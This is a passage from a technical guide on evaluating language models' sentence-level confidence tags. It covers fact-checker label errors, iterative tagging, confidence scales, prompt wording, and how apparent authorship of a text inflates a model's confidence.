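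Atomic claims locate errors most precisely, but the evaluator has to extract them from the text, usually with a language model. Each claim must make sense on its own, so a sentence such as "It closed in 1987" has to be rewritten to name the factory. A panel of three models flagged 1.7% of the claims in *ClaimDB* because they could not be understood on their own. The evaluator should split the text once, check the result and freeze the list of claims along with the text. If each tagger split the text separately, the taggers would again be rating different statements.

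Some sentences are only partly true, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868", which has the right city but the wrong year. A strict rule labels this sentence 0 because part of it is false, while a graded rule might label it 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' checker used a graded rule, rating partly correct sentences 4 to 6 out of 10. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) applies a similar rule to atomic claims, giving 0.5 to those the evidence partly supports.

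The instructions to the tagger must match the labelling rule. Suppose a tagger correctly judges both claims about Curie, one true and one false. If asked for the probability that the whole sentence is correct, it should answer 0. The squared penalty for that answer is 0 under the strict rule but 0.25 under the graded one. For an answer of 0.5, the penalties swap. In the LoVeC comparison, models were prompted for their certainty that the sentence was "factually correct", which suggests the strict rule, but the labels were graded. The trained models could learn the graded rule from their training, while the untrained ones had only the prompt. Part of the trained models' advantage may therefore come from learning how the checker scores half-true sentences.

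An evaluation also needs a rule for claims that the evidence cannot settle. Of Meyer and colleagues' 100 biographical claims, 83 were supported, five were contradicted and 12 lacked sufficient evidence. Leaving out the 12 gives a base rate of 94%, and counting them as false gives 83%. A tagger that always answers the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.054 in the first case and 0.141 in the second. *Trust Before Fusion* scores such claims as 0, which makes sense for measuring how much support an answer has. If the aim is to measure truth, however, this rule penalises a tagger for being confident about an obscure but correct fact. An evaluator of confidence tags should leave these claims out and report how many there were.

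### Checking the facts

Few evaluators can afford to pay people to check every sentence, so most use a language model with access to evidence instead. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the sentences together with Wikipedia pages or, for WildHallu, the top ten Google results on the subject. The model had to assess each detail, such as a name or date, before rating the sentence.

To test this checker, two people with master's degrees in computer science rated 312 sentences from 50 WildHallu answers, following the same instructions as GPT-4o. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with each other, and GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with their average. GPT-4o therefore ranked the sentences almost as consistently as a second person would. But a constant difference between GPT-4o's ratings and people's would not affect the correlation. If GPT-4o rated every sentence two points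 lower than the people did, a tagger that agreed exactly with the people would have a Brier score of 0.04 instead of 0. A study that reports Brier scores and ECE should therefore also report the average difference between the checker's ratings and people's.

An older model can check answers about as well as a newer one. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares GPT-4o's judgments of a sample of 200 short answers with those of two people and the newer GPT-5.5. GPT-4o agreed with the people's consensus almost exactly as often as GPT-5.5 did.

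Automatic labels tend to err by marking true statements as false. In Meyer and colleagues' study, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the biographical claims against Wikipedia and labelled 20 of them contradicted. The researchers inspected all 20 by hand and overturned 15 of the labels. They also asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, and a program marked the answers by matching them to a list. It rejected "James Hazell", for example, because the listed answer was "Hazell". After the researchers corrected four of DeepSeek's labels and three of Claude's and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude.

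Such mistakes matter especially in confidence research, because a correct, high-confidence answer that is mislabelled as wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. However, Meyer and colleagues inspected only the statements that the automatic checks had rejected. This inspection can raise measured accuracy but never lower it, because it misses false statements that the checks accepted.

Two other audits checked both "supported" and "unsupported" labels. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators judged 300 claims without seeing the labels from VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. If a checker with these error rates labelled 800 of 1,000 claims true and 200 false, about 846 would actually be true, so the labels would understate the text's accuracy.

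In *LazyMem* (2026), three experts reviewed 3,768 verdicts by an automatic judge on answers to questions about long conversations. They found 294 mistakes, and in 293 of them the judge had rejected a correct answer. An audit with a limited budget should therefore mostly check the "false" labels, while still sampling the "true" ones.

Some of these errors come from unwritten rules. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two models checked machine-written claims about statistics. The researchers chose models from different families to limit the bias of models towards their own family. One model often called a claim false for rounding a number, until the researchers changed the prompt. When the other model called a claim false, the reason was usually also rounding. An evaluator can prevent this by deciding in advance how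 much rounding is acceptable and telling both the checker and the taggers.

### When labels and tags share a bias

Whether wrong labels change the ranking of taggers depends on how the mistakes relate to the tags. Santilli and colleagues, in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed two cases. In the first, the mistakes have nothing to do with the tags once the real truth of each statement is taken into account. Let $u$ be the share of "true" labels that are right and $v$ the share of "false" labels that are right. Their formula then simplifies to

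$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (u+v-1)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{real}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With VeriScore's figures, $u = 0.97$ and $v = 0.65$, a tagger with a real AUROC of 0.90 gets a measured AUROC of 0.75, and one with a real AUROC of 0.80 gets 0.69. Both scores move towards 0.5, and the gap between them shrinks because better taggers' scores fall more, but the better tagger stays ahead as long as $u + v$ is greater than 1. Amit and colleagues calculated that if 10% of labels are wrong at random in a balanced set, a perfect tagger gets a measured AUROC of 0.90.

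In the second case, the same feature of the text, such as sentence length, influences both the mistakes and the tags. Suppose a frozen text has 100 short and 100 long sentences, and 70 of each are true. The checker judges every short sentence correctly, but it rejects 20 of the true long ones because it can't find every detail in the evidence.

| Sentences | Really true | Labelled true | Labelled false |
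|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| 100 long | 70 | 50 | 50 |

One tagger gives every short sentence 0.8 and every long sentence 0.6. It knows nothing about the facts, and its real AUROC is 0.50. Against the checker's labels, however, it ranks 70 × 50 = 3,500 of the 9,600 true-false pairs correctly and ties on 4,600, for an AUROC of

$$\frac{3{,}500 + 0.5 \times 4{,}600}{9{,}600} = 0.60.$$

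A second tagger with the opposite tendency, giving higher confidence to longer sentences, scores 0.40. Neither tagger is more informative than the other, yet the labels separate their scores by 0.21 before rounding. Keeping the text fixed doesn't help, because the sentences still differ in length and the taggers still respond to length differently. Adding more sentences of the same kind wouldn't help either, since they would bring more of the same mistakes.

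Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods on answers from four models, using seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. For each model, the methods rated the same answers, but their ranking depended on how the answers were labelled. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive with the other methods when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity with a reference answer, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

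Santilli and colleagues also collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed most closely with people, so the researchers recommend using them after checking them against human labels for each new task.

They warn against using the same model as judge and tagger, because the two would tend to make the same mistakes. If the model has learned a popular myth as fact, it will both tag and label the myth as true. Training a tagger on a judge's labels can have a similar effect. The LoVeC comparison used GPT-4o's labels for both DPO training and the test, so the DPO version could have learned GPT-4o's biases along with the facts.

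Two further results suggest this explains at most a small part of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the DPO version on labels from Llama-3-8B instead, its Brier score on WildHallu rose from 0.060 to 0.072, still half the 0.145 of LUQ, the strongest earlier method they tested. Another version, trained with the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, used a copy of the original Llama model to check facts during training and scored 0.057.

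Biased labels can also reverse a comparison of fact-checking systems. *AtomCite* (2026) compares systems that decide whether a cited page supports a claim. Under the raw automatic labels, a system that read only the text extracted from each page scored better than one that examined the page image. Human annotators found that the text-only system was rejecting nearly half of the claims that the pages supported. Many of these wrong rejections matched errors in the automatic labels, so they had been counted as correct.

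### Labels computed by a program

An evaluator can avoid judges by using statements whose truth a program can compute. Amit and colleagues built the SALT benchmark this way. Its tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting what a piece of code will output, translating a DNA sequence into its complement and finding all the animals named in a passage. A program generates each problem and its only correct answer. It then splits the model's answer into units, such as the entries of a matrix, and compares each unit with the correct one at the same position. The six main tasks yield more than 50,000 units.

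SALT scores models on their own outputs, but an evaluator could freeze the outputs of one author model and give them to every tagger. The errors would be natural, because a model made them, and the labels would need no checker. The evaluator could also easily choose the base rate by making the problems larger or smaller.

Even computed labels depend on a convention. If the correct list is "cat, dog, horse, owl" and the model writes "dog, horse, owl", comparison by position marks all three animals wrong, although each belongs in the list. Amit and colleagues tried an alignment method that allows for missing items, and measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept strict positions for their main results because a correct value in the wrong place can be as harmful as a wrong value. A tagger needs to be told which convention applies. Otherwise it may give "dog" a high tag because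 that animal is in the passage, and lose points because "dog" should have come second.

A more serious limitation is the kind of knowledge the tasks require. A tagger can check a matrix entry by redoing the multiplication, whereas checking a claim about an obscure chemist depends on what the tagger remembers or can look up. A good score on computed labels is therefore weak evidence that a tagger will do well on biographies or medical explanations. Computed labels are more useful for testing the evaluation itself. If two taggers differ on encyclopaedic text but not on text with computed labels, the evaluator should check whether the difference comes from knowledge or from mistakes in the encyclopaedic text's labels.

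### Blind checking and ageing text

The checker should not see the tags. A person or model that sees a tag of 0.95 on a doubtful claim may be more willing to accept it, which would make the tagger look better than it is. In Meyer and colleagues' biography test, the model that labelled the claims did not see their confidence scores. Each annotator for *AtomCite* saw only the claims and their cited pages, in a different order from the other annotators. With a frozen text, the simplest safeguard is to finish labelling before any model starts tagging.

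Later corrections can still introduce bias. Suppose an evaluator re-checks only the labels that a favoured tagger disputes. Each correction will raise that tagger's score, while wrong labels that lower its rivals' scores stay in place. To avoid this, the *AtomCite* audit also re-checked labels that only rival systems disputed. Of the labels that AtomCite's own system disputed, 72.9% were wrong, compared with 2.3% of those that only the rivals disputed. The corrections favoured AtomCite, but they are credible because the labels disputed by its rivals received the same check.

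Correct labels can also go out of date. A sentence naming a company's chief executive may be true when the evaluator checks it and false a year later. If a newer model has information about the change and tags the sentence 0.1, it receives a penalty of 0.81 against the old label of 1, and a model with outdated information gets the better score. Meyer and colleagues' study does not cover claims whose truth changes over time. An evaluator who wants to include them should record the date of the evidence and ask taggers to judge the text as of that date.

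A published text may also end up in the training data of later models, perhaps with its labels. A model could then recall that a sentence was marked false without being able to judge a similar one. Keeping the labels private reduces this risk but makes the results harder for others to check. SALT avoids the problem by generating new items for each evaluation. For encyclopaedic text, the evaluator can label the author model's answers to new questions. Older taggers must then also rate the new text, because their scores on the old text cannot be compared with scores on the new one.

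## Collecting the confidence tags

Once the text and its labels are final, the evaluator collects a tag from every tagger for every statement. The text is the same for all taggers, but the prompts may differ in how much of it they show, what scale they use, and whether they let the model reason before it answers.

### Iterative tagging step by step

To tag sentence $i$ in iterative tagging, the model receives the question, every earlier sentence with the tag it gave that sentence, and sentence $i$ itself. Zhang and colleagues define the tag as the most probable score at that point:

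$$k_i = \underset{k\,\in\,\{0,\dots,10\}}{\arg\max}\; P_m\bigl(k \mid q,\,(s_1,k_1),\dots,(s_{i-1},k_{i-1}),\,s_i\bigr), \qquad c_i = \frac{k_i}{10}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $k_i$ is the score on the scale from 0 to 10, and $P_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to a score as the next piece of text.

The LoVeC prompt tells the model to end each sentence with a whole number between an opening and a closing marker, both labelled "confidence". In iterative tagging, the evaluator supplies the sentence and the opening marker, and the model supplies the number. The evaluator then adds the closing marker and the next sentence. If a tagger gave the Stiff Person Syndrome paragraph its original tags, the first three steps would look like this:

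| Step | What the model receives after the question | Score it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sentence 1 (a rare autoimmune disorder), opening marker | 8 |
| 2 | Sentence 1 with its 8, sentence 2 (a lack of dopamine causes it), opening marker | 4 |
| 3 | Sentence 1 with its 8, sentence 2 with its 4, sentence 3 (it affects the trunk and limbs), opening marker | 8 |

The model can't revise a tag after giving it. Sentence 5 mentions an antibody test, which fits an autoimmune disorder better than a lack of dopamine, but by then the tag on sentence 2 is final.

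The procedure fixes the sentences but not the tags between them, so a tagger that gave sentence 2 a 9 would rate sentence 3 in a slightly different context from one that gave sentence 2 a 4.

The evaluator also has to take care when reading a score of 10. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some models treat 10 as one token, while others write a 1 and then a 0. For models that split the number, the evaluator has to compare the probability of a 1 followed by the closing marker with the probability of a 1 followed by a 0. Otherwise a tagger that is almost certain of a sentence could appear to have given it 1 out of 10.

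### What each method shows the model

An evaluator can also ask about each sentence in a separate request, with or without the rest of the text, or ask for all the tags at once. These methods give the model different information.

| Method | Earlier sentences | Later sentences | Its own earlier tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative tagging | yes | no | yes |
| Each sentence alone | no | no | no |
| Each sentence with the full text | yes | yes | no |
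| Whole text in one request | yes | yes | yes |

Rating each sentence alone works for atomic claims, but not for a sentence such as "It mainly affects the muscles of the trunk and limbs", which doesn't name its subject.

Adding the full text solves this problem and lets the model compare the sentence with what comes later. For example, the claim that doctors treat the syndrome with antibiotics looks more doubtful next to the later statement that there is no cure and drugs only manage the symptoms. The order of the requests doesn't matter, and every tagger receives the same input.

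Tagging the whole text in one request takes the least compute, but the tags can be hard to match to the sentences. If the model returns five tags for six sentences, the evaluator can't tell which sentence was skipped. The evaluator should therefore number the sentences and ask for each number with its tag. Asking the model to copy out the text and insert tags is riskier, because the model may change the wording.

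The methods in the LoVeC comparison did not all receive the same information. For two of the baselines, P(True) and a prompted score from 0 to 10, Zhang and colleagues gave the model one sentence with the full paragraph as context, using a prompt template that had no slot for the question. The iterative taggers received the question, the text so far and their own earlier tags, but no later sentences.

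On the WildHallu questions, the prompted baseline had a Brier score of 0.203 and a Spearman correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.060 and 0.60 for the DPO-trained Llama. The baseline had more of the text, so a lack of text can't explain its worse results. But the two methods also differed in the prompt, the question and the earlier tags, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from training.

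The untrained models' results suggest that the method of asking for confidence can affect scores a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also prompted the original Llama model directly, which gave a Brier score of 0.108 on WildHallu, about half its score when rating one sentence at a time. The original Gemma model did better rating single sentences (0.185) than with direct prompting (0.225). To measure the effect of training, an evaluator should collect tags from the trained and untrained models in the same way.

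### The effect of earlier tags

If a model's last three confidence tags were all 9s and are still in its context, it may give the next sentence a 9 just to match them. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier tags from the trained versions of Llama and had them rate the WildHallu text again, and every score got worse.

| Training method | Earlier tags | Brier | ECE for graded labels | Spearman |
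|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | shown | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.570 |
| GRPO | hidden | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.430 |
| DPO | shown | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.604 |
| DPO | hidden | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.523 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an earlier tag acts as an anchor, helping the model rate the current sentence instead of the whole text so far. They conclude there is no sign of harmful bias and recommend showing the tags. Elsewhere, they say the same test confirmed that earlier scores do not affect the model's confidence, which contradicts these results.

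The test also changed more than the tags. According to its description, the model with hidden tags received only the question, the current sentence and the sentence just before it. Hiding the tags this way removes only one tag for sentence 2, but for sentence 6 it removes five tags and the first four sentences. The input also no longer matches the training format, in which a tag followed every sentence. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the tags.

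A cleaner test would keep every sentence and marker in place and change only the numbers, for example by replacing each earlier tag with a 5. To test for bias directly, an evaluator could change the tag on sentence 1 from 8 to 2 and measure how much the later tags change. Some change may be justified, because a low tag can indicate that the model knows little about the subject. But if the later tags change just as much when the evaluator picks the new number at random, the model is basing them on that number rather than on the facts.

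Until someone runs such a test, a tagger trained with earlier tags visible should still see them, since removing them would change the input format it was trained on. For models that are only prompted, it is safer to have them rate each sentence separately, given the question and full text, because every model then gets identical input and has no earlier tags to follow.

### Choosing a scale

Models make little use of the extra values that a scale from 0 to 100 offers over one from 0 to 10. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in their own answers to knowledge, mathematics and common-misconception questions. On the scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, but only 79% of its answers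 to those questions were correct.

Dai and Wang then compared scales with tops of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Averaged over these six models and one more, the M-ratio was 0.70 on the shortest scale, peaked at 0.82 on the 0–20 scale, and was 0.76 on the 0–100 scale. This measure is questionable here because Dai and Wang calculated both $d'$ and meta-d′ from confidence and correctness, the same construction that led Cacioli to abandon the M-ratio for open-ended questions. ECE, which doesn't have that problem, was also best (lowest) on the 0–20 scale for all six main models. GPT-5.2, for example, had an ECE of 0.05 on that scale, compared with 0.07 on the 0–10 scale and 0.08 on the 0–100 scale.

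The loss from a coarse scale is small in theory. If a tagger has to round a probability $q$ to $c$, its expected Brier score rises by $(c-q)^2$. On a scale from 0 to 10, the rounding error is at most 0.05, so the increase is at most 0.0025. On a scale from 0 to 5, the increase is at most 0.01. Rounding matters more for ranking when nearly every statement is true, since probabilities of 0.96 and 0.99 both become 10 out of 10.

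Unusual ranges cause more problems. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the responses fell clearly outside the range. When they asked for a number from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the responses clustered near the top and every model's M-ratio fell.

Some evaluators ask for words instead of numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to express confidence in its own answers in several formats. On mathematics questions, AUROC was 0.74 with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with probabilities. On general questions, words again had the lowest AUROC but the best ECE, at 0.24 compared with 0.26 and 0.33 for the other two formats.

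If the tags are words, the evaluator must also decide which probability each word stands for. Suppose half of the statements that a tagger calls "low" are true. For the same answers, the mean penalty on these statements is 0.41 if the evaluator converts "low" to 0.1 and 0.26 if the evaluator converts it to 0.4.

Even a number needs a definition if the evaluator scores it as a probability. The LoVeC prompt describes 0 as "likely incorrect" and 10 as "very likely correct" but doesn't define the numbers between them. A model could reasonably use 7 to mean "fairly sure" and lose points because the evaluator reads it as 70%. The prompt should therefore define a 7 to mean that about 70% of the sentences with that tag are true.

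The evidence slightly favors a 0 to 20 scale for models that only receive a prompt, though it comes from short answers the models wrote themselves. A tagger trained on another scale should keep that scale, and the evaluator can convert its tags to probabilities before scoring.

### The most probable score or an average

Taking only the most probable score discards information. Suppose a tagger's most probable score for two sentences is 9, with a probability of 70% each time. For one sentence the other 30% is on 10, and for the other it is on 6. Both get a tag of 0.9, although the model has more doubt about one of them. The evaluator can keep this difference by averaging over all eleven scores:

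$$\bar c_i = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} \frac{k}{10}\,P_m(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} P_m(k)}.$$

The sentences then get tags of 0.93 and 0.81. The denominator removes any probability that the model gave to text other than a valid score.

Averaging makes sense only if the probabilities of neighbouring scores reflect degrees of confidence. Zhang and colleagues examined these probabilities for a false sentence about an AI model called MiniGPT4. The GRPO version's most probable score was 2, followed by 3, 4 and 5. For a version trained only to imitate examples, the most probable score was 0, followed by 10. If that version's probabilities were 50% for 0 and 40% for 10, with the rest on 1, the most probable score would give a tag of 0 and the average would give 0.41. The average would suggest moderate doubt, even though 90% of the probability was on the two extremes.

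The probabilities also reflect a bias toward certain numbers. In two open models that Dai and Wang examined, multiples of five received 92% and 94% of the probability on a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 0 to 20, these shares fell to 67% and 70%, even though multiples of five make up about a fifth of the numbers on both scales. Averaging makes the tags more varied but doesn't remove this bias.

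Many commercial models don't provide token probabilities. An evaluator can instead ask for the same tag several times and average the replies, if the model's settings allow random variation. These settings may differ between models. Meyer and colleagues could set the temperature, which controls this randomness, for DeepSeek Flash but had to use the provider's default for Claude Sonnet 5.

The main comparison should read the score the same way for every tagger. If probabilities are available for only some models, averaging for those models alone would give them fewer ties and possibly a better AUROC. The written score is available from every model, so it is the natural choice. An evaluator can report averages separately for the models that allow them.

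A method that measures confidence without asking the model for a number needs its own entry in the results. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026), for example, calculates uncertainty from a model's internal activations and the spread of its next-token probabilities while it reasons. The score covers the model's whole chain of reasoning, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to rate individual sentences in a frozen text.

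### Malformed tags and refusals

Some responses contain no usable tag. In Dai and Wang's pilot test, about 8% of responses gave a decimal or a range such as "85–90" when the prompt did not ask for a whole number. In their main experiments, they asked for a whole number and excluded responses in the wrong format.

Excluding replies is a problem in a fixed-content evaluation because the taggers are no longer scored on the same statements. Suppose a tagger has a Brier score of 0.10 on 80 easy statements and 0.30 on 20 hard ones, for an overall score of 0.14. If it refuses to rate the hard statements and the evaluator drops them, its score improves to 0.10.

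The evaluator should decide how to handle missing tags before collecting any. A reasonable rule is to repeat the request once and then enter 0.5 for any tag that is still missing, which gives a penalty of 0.25 whether the statement is true or false. In the example, the tagger would score 0.13, so refusing would still help it slightly, but much less than before. The evaluator should report the number of missing tags next to the score. In iterative tagging, the evaluator also has to fill in a missing tag before asking about the next sentence, and a 5 is consistent with the 0.5 used for scoring.

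A number outside the scale should count as malformed. If a model answers 85 on a scale from 0 to 10, it probably means 85%, but then a 1 from the same model could mean either 10% or 1%. An evaluator who guesses what each reply means after seeing the labels could favour one tagger.

Software can often prevent these errors by allowing only valid numbers as replies. This restriction also forces a number from a model that might otherwise have refused. An evaluator who restricts the replies should do so for every tagger that supports it and report which ones do not.

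### Reasoning before the tag

A model that reasons before giving a tag can check dates, redo a calculation or look for contradictions, which makes it a different tagger from the same model answering at once. Dai and Wang did not ask for reasoning about confidence, so that they could measure the effect of the scale alone. The LoVeC taggers also give the number immediately after the sentence.

Some current models can't answer without reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation lists several in *Claude API errors*, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 lets users turn reasoning off. A comparison of these models can therefore use the same setting for all of them only if reasoning is on.

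If a model can run with or without reasoning, it is best to collect tags both ways. Tags collected with reasoning show how well the model can check the text when it has time, while those collected without it are closer to what a reader would get from tags produced quickly and with little compute. The evaluator should record the reasoning setting and the average number of tokens used, since one model may use far more tokens per sentence than another.

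Models don't use the whole confidence scale even when they reason. Wang and colleagues collected answers to mathematics questions from three models before training them, and fewer than 5% of the stated probabilities were below 0.5. Confidence was mostly high even when the answers were wrong.

Reasoning also changes what an average over scores means. Once a model has concluded that a date is wrong, the probabilities of the scores depend on that conclusion, and another attempt might reach a different one. To include this variation, the evaluator has to let the model reason several times and average the resulting tags.

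### When an interface does not allow prepared turns

In its original form, iterative tagging requires the evaluator to write the beginning of the model's reply and have the model continue it. Software for open models supports this. The code change *server, webui* added a `continue_final_message` setting to llama.cpp, a program for running such models. The setting matches the one in the vLLM and transformers libraries.

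Commercial services may not allow prepared replies. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a Claude model that supports them continues directly from the last words the user supplied, but Claude models from version 4.6 onwards return an error. Anthropic instead recommends instructions in the system prompt, which sets the general rules for a conversation, or structured outputs, which force the reply into a chosen format. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* explains that even when prepared replies were available, they did not work with extended reasoning. Providers change these rules, so an evaluator should check the current documentation for every model before choosing a procedure.

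The simplest substitute is an ordinary request that contains the question, the sentences so far with their tags, and the current sentence, then asks for one number. The model receives the same information as in iterative tagging, but the text is in the user's turn instead of the model's own, which may affect who appears to have written it. If one model in a comparison needs this substitute, all of them should use it. An evaluator can still run the original procedure on the models that allow it to check how much their scores change.

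### How many wordings to run

Even small changes in the request can alter the tags. Meyer and colleagues tested this on 99 trivia answers from DeepSeek Flash and 99 from Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had already rated its own answers with a P(True) prompt. The researchers kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with two other prompts. In one, they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted the result from one.

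| Model | New question | Mean change in tag | Answers crossing 0.8 | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability correct | 0.084 | 9.1% | 0.920 → 0.944 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability incorrect | 0.043 | 4.0% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability correct | 0.053 | 4.0% | 0.959 → 0.927 or 0.909 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability incorrect | 0.066 | 6.1% | 0.959 → 0.927 or 0.909 |

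The two new questions lowered Claude's AUROC to 0.927 and 0.909. Asking DeepSeek for the probability of being correct raised its AUROC. If a reader checked every answer tagged below 0.8, rewording the question would change whether they checked four to nine of the 99 answers.

The changes in AUROC are less certain than the changes in the tags. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so one error can move AUROC by more than 0.1. Some of the movement in Claude's tags may also be random, because the researchers could not set its temperature to zero. An evaluator can measure this random movement by running the original wording twice, then compare it with the movement between wordings.

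A shift in the tags doesn't necessarily change a comparison. Dai and Wang tried three wordings with GPT-5.2, including one that asked it to act as a well-calibrated forecaster and one that reversed the meaning of the scale's ends. Reversing the ends slightly lowered the M-ratio, but the 0–20 scale had an advantage of 0.03 over the 0–100 scale with every wording. An evaluator comparing taggers likewise needs to know whether the difference between them remains when the wording changes.

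Every tagger should be tested with every wording, and the evaluator should choose the wordings before seeing any scores. Reporting only each tagger's best result would reward taggers that are sensitive to wording. If the effects of three wordings are independent and follow a bell curve, a tagger's best result will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better than its average result.

The evaluator should also average the scores rather than the tags. For a statement with label $y$ and tags $c_1, \dots, c_W$ from $W$ wordings, whose mean is $\bar c$,

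$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}(c_w-y)^2 = (\bar c-y)^2 + \frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}(c_w-\bar c)^2.$$

The last term is the variance between wordings. Averaging the tags before scoring removes this term from the Brier score and makes the tagger look better than it would with a typical single prompt. Averaging is legitimate if the tagger will use several prompts in practice, but the evaluator should then report it as a separate method.

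Three wordings are a sensible minimum: a direct question, a paraphrase and a reversed question. If two taggers are equally good and each wording is equally likely to favour either one, all three wordings will favour the same tagger a quarter of the time. With five wordings, all five will favour the same tagger about 6% of the time. Three are therefore enough when the gap between taggers is much larger than the differences between wordings, but a closer comparison needs at least five.

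## Own text, other models' text and the effect of apparent authorship

A prompt also affects who appears to have written the text a model has to rate. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of labelled turns, so text in a user's turn looks like something a person sent, and text in an assistant's turn looks like the model's own earlier reply. An evaluator can put any text in either turn, whether or not the model wrote it, which gives four combinations of real and apparent authorship.

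| | In the assistant's turn (looks like the tagger's own) | In the user's turn (looks like someone else's) |
|---|---|---|
| **The tagger wrote it** | Free-form tagging, or a follow-up question about the model's last answer | The model's answer, copied into a new conversation |
| **Another model wrote it** | Iterative tagging of another model's text | An ordinary request to check a text |

Moving a text from one column to the other shows the effect of apparent authorship, because the text stays the same. The effect of real authorship is harder to measure, because changing the author also changes the text.

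Some prompts contain conflicting cues about who wrote a text. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own answer in the instructions, under the label "Your previous answer". If an evaluator used that prompt with a frozen text by another model, the label would be false.

### The same answer in different turns

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, put identical answers in the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked models how confident they were that each answer was correct. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of the open Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, and a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0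 to 1.

Most of the questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers also used MMLU questions without the options, math word problems from GSM8K, and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The table shows how much higher average confidence was in the assistant's turn.

| Questions | Models | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
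| MMLU, four options | Six open models | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU, no options | Six open models | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| GSM8K | Six open models | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
| TruthfulQA | Six open models | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU, four options | GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, every open model gave higher confidence with every method when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. Average ECE was also higher in the assistant's turn, by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Confidence rose even for some wrong answers that had correctly received low confidence in the user's turn. In one cluster, it went from close to zero to as much as 60%.

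Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that a model trusts an answer because it assumes it would not have given one it doubted. But the researchers asked about all four options for every question, so at least three of the four were not the model's own choice. The experiment therefore tests the effect of an answer appearing to be the model's own, whether or not it is.

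The wording of the prompts changed too. The percentage and phrase prompts asked about "your answer" in the assistant version and "the answer" in the user version. The assistant version opened with a request to answer the question, while the user version opened with a statement that the question came with an answer. Some of the difference may come from this wording rather than from which turn contained the answer.

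The effect on ECE also depends on the base rate. With four options per question, only 25% of the answers were correct. A consistent model's confidence in the four options would add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the answers were in the user's turn and from about 198% to 315% when they were in the assistant's turn. Because the models were already overconfident, raising their confidence made ECE worse.

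On a text that is mostly true, the same increase could improve calibration. Suppose a model's tags average 0.60 in the user's turn and 0.78 in the assistant's turn. If 25% of the statements are true, the average tag is too high by 0.35 in the user's turn and by 0.53 in the assistant's turn. If 90% are true, it is too low by 0.30 in the user's turn and by 0.12 in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend the user's turn for better calibration, and average ECE was lower there for every set of questions they tried. That result may not hold for a very accurate frozen text.

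### A change of turn can change the winner

The effect of placing the answer in the assistant's turn varies widely between models, so placement matters more in a comparison than it would if every model's confidence rose by the same amount. With the percentage prompt on MMLU, moving the answer to the assistant's turn raised confidence by 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.354 for Qwen3 30B.

With the phrases, this difference reversed the ranking of the two models. The table shows their Brier scores for the same answers.

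| Model | Assistant's turn | User's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.382 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.492 | 0.064 |

With the phrases, Llama had the better Brier score in the assistant's turn, and Qwen had a much better one in the user's turn. A tagger that always answered 25% would score 0.188, which is better than either model's score in the assistant's turn. The reversal also depended on the confidence scale, since Llama scored better in both turns with P(True) and with percentages. An evaluator who tested only one placement with the phrases would not see that the ranking changes with placement and scale.

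### Trust in users and trust in earlier answers

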